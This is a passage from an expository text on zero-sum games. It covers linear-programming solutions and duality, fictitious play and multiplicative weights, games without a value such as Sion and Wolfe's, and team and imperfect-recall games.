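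If ties are possible, there is no such shortcut. The 2024 paper proves this with a matrix of zeros in which each row has a −2 in a random place. One of the −2s is changed to either 1 or −1. If it becomes 1, the matrix has a saddle point worth 0, and if it becomes −1, there is almost always no saddle point. An algorithm that hasn't found the changed entry can only guess whether a saddle point exists, and finding that entry means searching row after row. Any algorithm that decides this correctly at least five times in six must therefore read a number of entries proportional to *n*² on some matrices, even if it makes random choices. But if we know that a saddle point exists, the 2023 method finds its value almost as fast as in the strict case.

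### The linear program

For mixed strategies there are infinitely many candidates, so we can't compare them one by one. But we can write the row player's problem as a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities *pᵢ* of the rows and a number *u*, the guarantee:

maximise *u*

subject to Σᵢ *pᵢ* *a*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *u* for every column *j*,

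Σᵢ *pᵢ* = 1, and *pᵢ* ≥ 0 for every row *i*.

There is one inequality for each column and none for the column player's mixes, because a guarantee that holds against every column also holds against every mix. The column player's program has the same form, with probabilities *qⱼ* and a limit *w*:

minimise *w*

subject to Σⱼ *qⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *w* for every row *i*,

Σⱼ *qⱼ* = 1, and *qⱼ* ≥ 0 for every column *j*.

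Every linear program has a dual, a second program that looks for the best bound on the first. To bound *u*, we can multiply the inequality for each column by a weight *qⱼ* ≥ 0 and add them up. If the weights sum to 1, the result is

*u* ≤ Σⱼ *qⱼ* Σᵢ *pᵢ* *a*(*i*, *j*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* Σⱼ *qⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*) ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ *qⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *p*, so it is an upper bound on every guarantee the row player could have. The column player's program finds the weights that make this bound smallest, so it is the dual of the row player's program. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, a program and its dual have the same best value if both have solutions that satisfy their constraints. These two programs always do, so their best values are equal. Von Stengel (2023) derives von Neumann's theorem this way in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*.

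### Solving a three-by-three game

Bialas's game from an earlier section has pure lower and upper values of −2 and 0. The last column and last row of this table show the solution we will find.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Row player's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3/25 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1 | −3 | 5/25 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | −2 | −1 | 17/25 |
| **Column player's probability** | 10/25 | 4/25 | 11/25 | |

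The row player's three inequalities are:

- Left: −4*p*₁ − *p*₃ ≥ *u*
- Centre: *p*₂ − 2*p*₃ ≥ *u*
- Right: *p*₁ − 3*p*₂ − *p*₃ ≥ *u*

Suppose all three hold with equality. Setting Left equal to Right gives 5*p*₁ = 3*p*₂, and setting Left equal to Centre gives *p*₃ = 4*p*₁ + *p*₂. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 3 : 5 : 17, and since they sum to 1, they are 3/25, 5/25 and 17/25. The guarantee is *u* = −12/25 − 17/25 = −29/25.

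Treating the column player's inequalities the same way gives probabilities in the ratio 10 : 4 : 11. Against these probabilities, the row player's expected payoff is −40/25 + 11/25 from Top, 4/25 − 33/25 from Middle, and −10/25 − 8/25 − 11/25 from Bottom, all equal to −29/25. The row player can guarantee −29/25 and the column player can prevent anything more, so both mixes are security strategies and the value is −1.16. This proves the solution correct, even though we began by guessing that every inequality was an equality.

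Bottom isn't a best response to any single column, but the row player uses it 68% of the time. It is a best response to the column player's mix, because it never does very badly.

A guess of this kind can lead to negative probabilities, and we then have to try again with fewer actions. There are 19 ways to choose the same number of actions for each player in a 3 by 3 game and 184,755 in a 10 by 10 game. The number roughly quadruples each time both players gain an action.

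Linear programming algorithms avoid this search. The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, treats the solutions that satisfy the constraints as a solid with flat faces. It starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

An ordinary computer solves a zero-sum game with 100 actions per player in a fraction of a second, as a linear program with 101 unknowns. LaValle's *Computation of randomized saddle points* incorrectly states that such games may be impractical to solve because every existing linear programming algorithm takes time at least exponential in the dimension. Some methods designed for problems with few dimensions do take exponential time, and Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially built examples. But Khachiyan's *Polynomial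 algorithms in linear programming* (1980) and Karmarkar's *A new polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming* (1984) both give methods whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem.

The number of steps in those two methods also depends on how many digits the payoffs have. Whether an algorithm could avoid this was a famous open problem until November 2026, when OpenAI solved it, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The number of edges between two corners can grow faster than any power of the problem's size, according to a result from the same week that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. So no rule for choosing edges can always make the simplex method fast from a badly placed starting corner.

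### Are games and linear programs the same problem?

Every zero-sum game can be written as a linear program, and von Neumann suspected that every linear program could also be written as a zero-sum game. When Dantzig described linear programming to him in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured was equivalent to his minimax theorem.

Dantzig published a reduction in 1951. Take the linear program of maximising *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0. Dantzig built a symmetric game with one action for each constraint, one for each variable, and one extra action. A symmetric game has value 0, so a security strategy guarantees at least 0 against every action. If *y*, *x* and *t* are the probabilities of the three groups of actions, this guarantee means that

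*Ax* ≤ *tb*, *yA* ≥ *tc* and *c*·*x* ≥ *b*·*y*.

If *t* is positive, *x*/*t* satisfies the constraints of the original program and *y*/*t* satisfies those of its dual. Their objective values are equal, so both are optimal.

A trivial example is the linear program that maximises *x* subject to 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1. Dantzig's game for it has rows (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), which is a form of rock, paper, scissors. The security strategy plays each action with probability 1/3. Dividing the probability of the action for *x* by the probability of the extra action gives *x* = 1, which is the optimum.

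The reduction fails if *t* is 0. For example, changing the constraint to 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 0 gives a game with rows (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0). Always playing the first row is a security strategy, but it gives the extra action probability 0, so we can't divide by *t*. Another security strategy, which plays the first and last rows equally often, gives the answer *x* = 0.

Dantzig knew about this case and handled it with an assumption about the game. Von Stengel shows that this assumption already implies the duality theorem Dantzig wanted to prove. Ilan Adler repaired the argument in 2013 by showing how any algorithm for solving games can either solve a linear program or prove that it has no optimal solution. Von Stengel adds one row to Dantzig's game, after which every security strategy for the row player either gives an optimal solution or proves that none exists. So a fast method for either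 problem gives a fast method for the other. Dimou extends most of this equivalence to conic programs, a broader class of optimisation problems.

### Fictitious play

Solving a linear program requires the whole matrix at once. George Brown proposed a simpler procedure in 1951, called fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's past choices:

1. Both players choose any action.
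2. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.
3. Each player chooses the action that would have done best against those counts.
4. Both repeat steps 2 and 3.

The procedure's output is a strategy for each player, given by how often that player has chosen each action. In the running example, with rows (3, 0) and (−1, 1), suppose the players start with Top and Right and choose them whenever there is a tie.

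| Round | Choices | Share of Top so far | Share of Left so far | Row player's frequencies guarantee | Column player's frequencies limit payment to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Bottom, Right | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | Bottom, Right | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Bottom, Left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Top, Left | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 6/5 |
| 6 | Top, Right | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
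| 100 | Bottom, Right | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

In round 5, for example, the column player has chosen Left once and Right three times. Top would have earned 3 against those choices and Bottom 2, so the row player chooses Top. The choices follow the same cycle of best responses as before, but the players stay longer in most cells on each lap. The frequencies still approach 2/5 and 1/5, though not steadily. The row player's frequencies are exactly right after round 5 but worse after round 6. The value, 3/5, always lies between the figures in the last two columns, so the difference between them shows how close the procedure is to the value.

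Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this difference shrinks to zero in every finite zero-sum game, but her proof guarantees only an extremely slow rate. Under her bound, halving the difference in a 10 by 10 game could take 262,144 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that four times as many rounds would always be enough to halve it, so that the difference after *t* rounds would be of order 1/√*t*.

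The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan refuted it in 2014 for players who may break ties in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a 10 by 10 game that has no ties after the first round and in which halving the difference takes eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number *k* from 2 up, a game in which the difference after *t* rounds is of order *t*^(−1/*k*), which shrinks more slowly the larger *k* is. With *k* = 8 the game has 76 actions per player, and each halving takes 256 times as many rounds. Karlin's rate holds for some classes of games, including rock, paper, scissors with varying stakes if both players start alike and break ties the same way. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a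 1998 result by Christopher Harris that a version played in continuous time, rather than in separate rounds, is faster, with a difference of order 1/*t*.

### When fictitious play never settles

Robinson's theorem concerns the set of equilibria. If a player has many security strategies, the frequencies could approach the set without ever settling on one member of it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that this must happen to a player under the following conditions:

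- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is always worse than some other action or mix.
- The player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size among all their mixes, rather than forming a single point or a thin slice.
- Every one of those equilibrium strategies gives every action a positive probability.
- The player's initial frequencies lie outside that region, which is automatic for a player who starts with no history.

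The result then holds no matter how the players break ties. Despite the paper's title, the result doesn't apply to all zero-sum games. The running example has only one equilibrium, so Robinson's theorem implies that the frequencies converge to it.

Moon's simplest example has rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4). The column player's security strategy is the third column, and the row player can guarantee 1/4 by choosing the first row with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the frequency of the first row is strictly inside that range, the column player keeps choosing the third column. That column has the same payoff in both rows, so it never changes which row looks better, and the row player keeps choosing the same row until the frequency leaves the range. The column player then switches to a column that favours the other row. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the frequency kept swinging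 between 1/4 and 3/4.

This barely weakens the guarantee, since every mix in the range is a security strategy. But a player can't judge whether the calculation is finished by waiting for the frequencies to settle. Someone who knows the matrix can use the difference between the two guarantees instead, as in the table above.

### Multiplicative weights

Fictitious play switches completely to whichever action has done best so far, even if its lead is tiny. Abernethy and colleagues note that several standard learning algorithms are smoothed versions of it. One of them, multiplicative weights, shifts probability gradually and has a much better error bound. Suppose we rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and the row player has *m* actions.

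1. Give every row a weight of 1.
2. Mix the rows with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Let the column player answer with the best column against that mix.
4. Multiply each row's weight by e^(*ηa*), where *a* is the row's payoff in that column and *η* is a small positive number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for *T* rounds.

To find the error, let *G* be the row player's total expected payoff, and let *B* be the total that the best single row would have earned against the same columns. The best row's final weight is e^(*ηB*), so the total weight is at least that. The total weight starts at *m*, and by an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding it grows in each round by a factor of at most e^(*ηg* + *η*²/8), where *g* is the expected payoff in that round. Therefore

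e^(*ηB*) ≤ *m* e^(*ηG* + *η*²*T*/8), and so *B* − *G* ≤ (ln *m*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *m* / *T*). Dividing by *T* then gives

*B*/*T* − *G*/*T* ≤ √(ln *m* / 2*T*).

Because the column player always answers with the best column, *G*/*T* is the average guarantee of the row player's mixes, so it can't exceed the value of the game. *B*/*T* is the most that the column player can lose by playing the columns with the frequencies chosen so far, so it can't be below the value. The best mix the row player has used and the column player's frequencies are therefore each within √(ln *m* / 2*T*) of the best possible guarantee.

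Reducing the error to 1% of the payoff range takes at most 34,539 rounds with 1,000 rows and at most 69,078 with a million rows, only twice as many. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds in every game, which is the rate Karlin conjectured for fictitious play.

### Games too large to write down

Some games have so many actions that even writing down a mixed strategy is impossible, because it might give each action a different probability. Lipton and Young prove in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that a player can do nearly as well by picking with equal probability from a short list of actions. If the opponent has *n* actions, some list of about (ln *n*)/(2*ε*²) actions, with repeats allowed, guarantees an expected payoff within *ε* times the payoff range of the value. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

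The proof draws *k* actions at random from a mixed security strategy. Against any one of the opponent's *n* actions, the expected value of the sample's average payoff is at least the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average falls short of the game's value by *ε* or more, as a fraction of the payoff range, is at most e^(−2*kε*²). If *k* is greater than (ln *n*)/(2*ε*²), this chance is less than 1/*n*. The expected number of opposing actions against which the sample falls short by that much is then less than 1, so at least one sample comes within *ε* of the value against every opposing action.

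For an error of 10%, the list needs 691 actions if the opponent has a million and 1,382 if the opponent has a trillion. The proof shows only that a good list exists, since it draws the actions from a security strategy that the player may be unable to find. But multiplicative weights can build one, consisting of the column player's *T* answers. The error bound gives the same length, (ln *m*)/(2*ε*²), for an opponent with *m* actions.

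That still requires finding the best answer to a mix in each round, which may be too hard in a huge game. Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues describe a less demanding method in *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games*. A player draws a random sample of actions for both sides, solves the resulting small game, and uses the solution, called a sampled security policy, in the full game. In their example, one player hides a treasure at one of *N* points and the other chooses an order in which to visit them. With 20 points, the searcher has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible routes.

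If the opponent also mixes over a random sample of actions, the player's outcome will probably be no worse than the value of the sampled game. Suppose the player samples 10 of their own actions and the opponent mixes over 10. If the player also samples 2,190 of the opponent's actions, the chance of a worse outcome is at most 5%, however large the full game is. That 5% is an average over the player's possible samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a policy with a higher risk. For a player who wants to reuse one policy many times, sampling 8,090 of the opponent's actions reduces the chance that the policy misses the 5% target to one in a million.

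This guarantee is much weaker than a security strategy's. It assumes that the player draws the opponent's actions from the same distribution as the opponent does. Bopardikar and colleagues show how many more samples a player needs if the distributions differ, but the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who can find the best reply to the player's policy. The value of the sampled game may also be far worse than that of the full game, because the sample may omit the player's best actions.

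## When do security strategies and equilibrium still differ after randomising?

The minimax theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many actions, can choose a complete plan at random, and loses exactly what the other gains. In such games, any pair of mixed security strategies is a saddle point. If any of these conditions fails, the players' security strategies may not form an equilibrium, even when they randomise.

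### Naming the larger number

In a game described by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, two players each name a positive whole number. The row player wins 1 for naming the larger number and loses 1 for naming the smaller. If the numbers are equal, neither player wins anything.

For any number a player names, a larger one beats it, so the pure lower value is −1 and the pure upper value is 1. Mixing doesn't help. Suppose the row player names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the column player answers 11, the row player loses with probability 1023/1024 and wins with probability 1/2048, so the row player's average payoff is about −0.9985. A larger answer brings the average closer to −1.

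The same happens with any mix. The probabilities of all the numbers add up to 1, so for some number *N*, the row player names *N* or less at least 99.9% of the time. A column player who names *N* + 1 wins at least that often. The lower value in mixed strategies is therefore still −1, and by the same argument the upper value is still 1. Every strategy has the same worst case and is therefore a security strategy, even always naming 1.

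### Conditions that guarantee a value

Maurice Sion published a very general minimax theorem in 1958. In the form given by Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, a zero-sum game has a value if it meets three conditions:

- Each player's strategies form a convex set.
- At least one of the two sets is compact. For a set of numbers, this means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints.
- The payoff is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the row player's choice, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the column player's choice.

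A payoff that depends on one number is quasi-concave if it never rises again after starting to fall, and quasi-convex if it never falls again after starting to rise. Upper semicontinuity means that the payoff can't suddenly drop when a sequence of row choices reaches its limit. Lower semicontinuity means that it can't suddenly rise when a sequence of column choices reaches its limit.

Von Neumann's theorem is a special case. In the running example, one player chooses the probability *p* of Top and the other chooses the probability *q* of Left, each between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is 5*pq* − *p* − 2*q* + 1, which is linear in *p* for fixed *q* and linear in *q* for fixed *p*, so all three conditions hold.

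Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the players' action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. For zero-sum games, this follows from Sion's theorem, because the mixed strategies over a compact action set form a convex, compact set, and the expected payoff is linear and continuous in each player's mixed strategy.

Glicksberg's theorem applies to two earlier games that had a gap in pure strategies. In the first, the payment is sin(*x* + *y*) and both players choose numbers from 0 to 2π. A row player who tosses a fair coin between 0 and π averages 0 against every *y*, and the column player can do the same, so the value is 0. In the second, the row player divides two units of troops between two battlefields and the column player divides one. If the row player tosses a fair coin to decide which battlefield gets both units, they win 1.5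 on average against any division. The column player can hold them to 1.5 by splitting their unit evenly, so the value is 1.5.

In the game of naming the larger number, neither player's set is compact, because the numbers have no upper limit. Sion's theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact, so limiting one player restores a value. If the row player can't name a number above a million, the column player always wins by naming a million and one, and the value is −1.

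### Sion and Wolfe's game

Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that has no value even though both players choose from a compact set. The row player chooses a number *x* from 0 to 1, and the column player chooses a number *y* from 0 to 1. The column player receives 1 if *y* is larger than *x* by less than 1/2. Neither player pays if the numbers are equal or *y* is larger by exactly 1/2. Otherwise, the row player receives 1.

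*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes the game as a contest over two battlefields. Each player has one unit of force. The row player sends *x* to the first battlefield, the column player sends *y*, and each sends the rest to the second, where the column player already has half a unit that can't move. The larger force wins each battlefield. The row player can never win both, so the payment is 1 if the row player wins one, −1 if they lose both, and 0 if they tie one and lose the other.

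The lower value is 1/3. The row player can guarantee this by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each:

| Column player's number | Against 0 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

To see that no mix guarantees more, let *s* be the probability that the row player's mix gives to numbers below 1/2.

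1. If *s* is at most 1/3, the column player can choose 1. The row player then wins only with a number below 1/2, so the average payment is at most *s*.
2. If *s* is more than 1/3, the column player can choose a number just below 1/2, close enough that nearly all of the probability *s* lies below it. The row player loses with probability close to *s* and wins with probability close to 1 − *s*, so the average payment is close to 1 − 2*s*, which is less than 1/3.

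The upper value is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, give Sion and Wolfe's strategy for the column player, which is to choose 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7, and 1 with probability 4/7:

| Row player's number | Against 1/4 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between 0 and 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
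| 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

No mix holds the row player to less. Let *A* be the probability that the column player's mix gives to numbers below 1/2, *B* the probability of exactly 1/2, *C* the probability of numbers strictly between 1/2 and 1, and *D* the probability of exactly 1. The row player has three good replies:

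- Choosing 0 earns at least *C* + *D* − *A*.
- Choosing 1 earns *A* + *B* + *C*.
- Choosing a number close enough to 1/2 from below earns as near as we like to *A* + *D* − *B* − *C*.

The average of these with weights 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 is (3*A* + 3*B* + 5*C* + 3*D*)/7, which is at least 3/7 because the four probabilities add up to 1. So at least one of the replies earns 3/7 or comes as close to it as we like.

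In both arguments, the player who knows the other's mix can choose a number just below 1/2 that is closer to 1/2 than almost any number the other might choose there. This is the game of naming the larger number again, restricted to numbers just below 1/2. Choosing 1/2 itself doesn't help. If the column player chooses 1, the row player wins with any number just below 1/2 but only ties with 1/2, and the same is true for the column player if the row player chooses 0. So the payoff is neither upper semicontinuous for the row player nor lower semicontinuous for the column player, and Sion's third condition fails.

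The gap is 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. As with pure strategies, the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least the gap, so at any pair of mixes at least one player can gain 1/21 or more. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/21. The payoff when both players use security strategies also depends on which ones they choose. Choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 also guarantees the row player 1/3. Against the column player's strategy above, it earns 3/7, while the row player's other security strategy earns only 1/3.

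### How much depends on the details

Glicksberg also showed that a zero-sum game on compact sets has a value if all the jumps in its payoff favour the same player. Sion and Wolfe's game therefore has a value if it is changed so that the same player wins every tie. If that is the row player, they can always win by choosing 1, so the value is 1. If it is the column player, the value is 0. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the column player can hold them to 0 by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

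An even smaller change is enough to create an equilibrium. In *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, Boudreau and Schwartz (2019) change the payment from 1 to 0 at a single point, where the row player chooses 1 and the column player chooses 0. The game then has an equilibrium in which both players choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and its value is 1/3. In the original game, the row player could earn 2/3 against that mix by always choosing 1. Boudreau and Schwartz call such a point a "hiding spot" and find hiding spots in several other games without an equilibrium.

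Real players usually choose from finitely many options, because money comes in cents and instruments have limited precision. Any finite version of the game has a value by von Neumann's theorem, but the value depends on the version. Aspect and Ewerhart restrict both players to the numbers 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n*, ..., 1. If *n* is even and at least 4, the value is 2/5 however fine the grid is. The row player chooses 0 and the largest grid number below 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. The column player chooses the largest grid number below 1/2 and 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5.

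These strategies are no use in the original game. As the grid gets finer, the last number below 1/2 approaches 1/2. If the row player replaces that number with 1/2, a column player who chooses 1 limits them to a payoff of 1/5, less than the 1/3 they could have guaranteed.

If *n* is odd, 1/2 is not on the grid, and no two grid numbers differ by exactly 1/2. With the original payment rule, the value is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart also try three rules that bring back ties near the missing boundary. Counting the pairs on both sides of it as ties gives a value of 2/5. Moving the boundary slightly in the column player's favour gives 1/3, and moving it slightly in the row player's favour gives 1/2. These changes shrink to nothing as the grid gets finer, yet 1/2 is above the original game's upper value of 3/7. If the rule is unchanged and the grid contains 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the value must lie between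 1/3 and 3/7, because the two security strategies are still available and still guarantee those amounts.

The race to get close to 1/2 explains much of this. Suppose the grids may differ between the players, but both contain 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1:

| Who can get closer to 1/2 from below | Value |
|---|---|
| Column player | 1/3 |
| Both equally | 2/5 |
| Row player | 3/7 |

Khan and colleagues derive the first two values and conclude that a game with a continuous range of actions isn't fully specified until we say which large finite sets the range stands for. Aspect and Ewerhart conclude more cautiously that finite approximations may be a poor guide to an infinite game. On both views, replacing a fine grid with a continuous range may lose the information that determines the value.

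Khan and colleagues keep that information by relaxing a rule of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means the chance that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If we require this only for finite lists, a player can put all their probability just below 1/2 while giving each number a probability of 0. Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in these finitely additive strategies.

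But such equilibria don't restore a value. In the game of naming the larger number, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose a number "larger than any particular number", and the payment can then be anything from −1 to 1. Only −1, 0 and 1 can arise as limits of finite versions of the game, depending on who can name the larger number. All the equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same payoff, but here a pair of strategies doesn't determine a payoff. Aspect and Ewerhart raise the related objection that the expected payoff may depend on whose choice we average over first. Khan and colleagues avoid this by using only limits of finite games, but then they have to choose which finite games to use.

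### Players who can't coordinate their own choices

Suppose the row player is a team of two partners who can't communicate once the game has started. Each partner picks 0 or 1, as does the column player. The team wins 1 if both partners match the column player, and nothing otherwise.

| Partners' choices | Column player picks 0 | Column player picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
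| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the partners can toss a coin together beforehand, out of the column player's sight, they can both pick 0 on heads and both pick 1 on tails. This guarantees the team an average of 1/2. The column player can keep the average from going higher by tossing a coin too, so the value is 1/2.

Now suppose the partners must randomise separately, picking 1 with probabilities *a* and *b*. The team wins with probability *ab* if the column player picks 1, and with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if the column player picks 0. The product of these probabilities is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1/16 because each factor is at most 1/4. The smaller probability is therefore at most 1/4, so the team can guarantee only 1/4, which it does when both partners toss fair coins.

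The column player still can't hold the team below 1/2, because the partners can both pick whichever number the column player picks more often. The lower value is 1/4 and the upper value is 1/2, and a shared coin would close this gap of 1/4. The gap grows with the number of partners. If *m* partners must all match, separate randomising guarantees only 1/2ᵐ, while a shared coin still guarantees 1/2.

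This game has finitely many actions and opposed payoffs, but it doesn't meet Sion's condition of quasi-concavity. If the column player tosses a fair coin, the team wins half the time whether both partners always pick 0 or both always pick 1. If each partner also tosses their own fair coin, which is halfway between these strategies, the team wins only a quarter of the time. Separate randomising reaches the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the picture used to prove the minimax theorem, but not their midpoint, so the region isn't convex.

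Whether the game has an equilibrium depends on whether the partners can change their strategies together. If they are separate players who can each change only their own strategy, all three players tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, and the team wins 1/4. Neither partner can gain alone, because the other partner's coin is still random. If the team can change both strategies at once, both partners can switch to always picking 0, which wins 1/2 against the opponent's fair coin. In that case there is no equilibrium in which the partners randomise separately, because the lower and upper values differ.

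### Teams and forgetful players

A team like this is equivalent to one forgetful player, such as someone who picks a number in the morning and another in the evening, but can't remember the first when picking the second. A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they knew or did earlier in the game. Bridge partners have imperfect recall as a team because each sees cards that the other doesn't. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to study team games and imperfect-recall games together.

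In a game with several moves, a player can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy draws a complete plan before the game begins, while a behavioural strategy makes a separate random draw at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two can achieve the same results if the player has perfect recall. Such a player can reproduce the effect of a drawn plan move by move, because their earlier moves are evidence of which plan they drew. The forgetful player above loses this evidence, so they can guarantee 1/2 with a mixed strategy but only 1/4 with a behavioural one.

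Behavioural strategies can do better than drawing a plan at random when a player is absent-minded, meaning they can't tell whether they have faced the same decision before. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, give the example of a taxi driver at a junction. Turning right ends the trip with 0. Turning left leads to a second junction that looks identical, where left pays 1 and right pays 4. Planning to turn left always gets 1 and planning to turn right always gets 0, so drawing one of these plans at random can't average more than 1. But a driver who turns left with probability *x* at each junction averages *x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*), which reaches 4/3 at *x* = 2/3.

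Computing security strategies is much harder for forgetful players. With perfect recall, a zero-sum game of several moves can be solved in a time that grows as a power of the size of the game. With imperfect recall, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues establish more exactly how hard it is when both players are forgetful but not absent-minded, and when everyone knows how many moves have been made:

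- Finding the best guarantee in mixed strategies is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ, so it is as hard as any problem that can be solved quickly with the help of a device that instantly answers NP questions.
- Finding the best guarantee in behavioural strategies is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains the whole of Δ₂ᴾ and, most complexity theorists believe, harder problems as well.

So agreeing on a plan in advance improves what a team can guarantee, and probably also makes the guarantee easier to find.

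Carminati and colleagues also provide a method for the mixed case, which converts the original game into an equivalent "belief game" with perfect recall that existing methods can solve. The belief game can be exponentially larger than the original, but a more compact representation limits the growth if there is little to forget. Its size is at most proportional to the number of positions in the original game times (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1), where *b* is the largest number of actions at any decision and *k* measures how much information a player can forget, or how much the partners' information differs. With two actions at each decision, every extra unit of *k* triples this bound. In their experiments, the method solves games with a low *k* much faster than earlier methods.

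Zheng and colleagues tackle behavioural strategies. The expected payoff is then a polynomial in the probabilities, such as the team's *ab* or the taxi driver's *x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*). To prove that a polynomial never exceeds some number, it is enough to write the difference as a sum of squares, because squares can't be negative. For the taxi driver,

4/3 − (*x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*)) = 3(*x* − 2/3)²,

so no strategy earns more than 4/3. The method searches for such proofs using squares of higher and higher degree, which gives better and better bounds. For a single forgetful player who isn't absent-minded, it reaches the exact answer at a level that depends on the number of decisions the player has to distinguish. For several players, it converges to an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if one exists, and otherwise proves that none does.

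Players still need a strategy when a game has no equilibrium. In the game with two partners, no equilibrium exists if the team can change both partners' strategies at once, but the team has a security strategy, which is for each partner to toss a fair coin.

### Payoffs that are not opposed

Suppose now that each player has their own payoffs, which need not add up to zero. A player's security strategy is still the one with the best worst case, and the amount it guarantees is the player's security level. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed the following game in 1972. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second, and both players now want their own payoff to be high.

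| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Sorin gives the game's only equilibrium, in which the row player plays Top with probability 1/2 and the column player plays Left with probability 1/3. The average payoffs are 2/3 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player.

These are exactly the players' security levels. The row player can guarantee 2/3 by playing Top with probability 1/3, since Left then pays 2 × 1/3 and Right pays 1 × 2/3. The column player can guarantee 1/2 by playing Left with probability 1/2. But the equilibrium strategies don't guarantee these amounts:

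| Row player's probability of Top | Row player gets against Left | Row player gets against Right | Column player gets from Left | Column player gets from Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (equilibrium) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 (security) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

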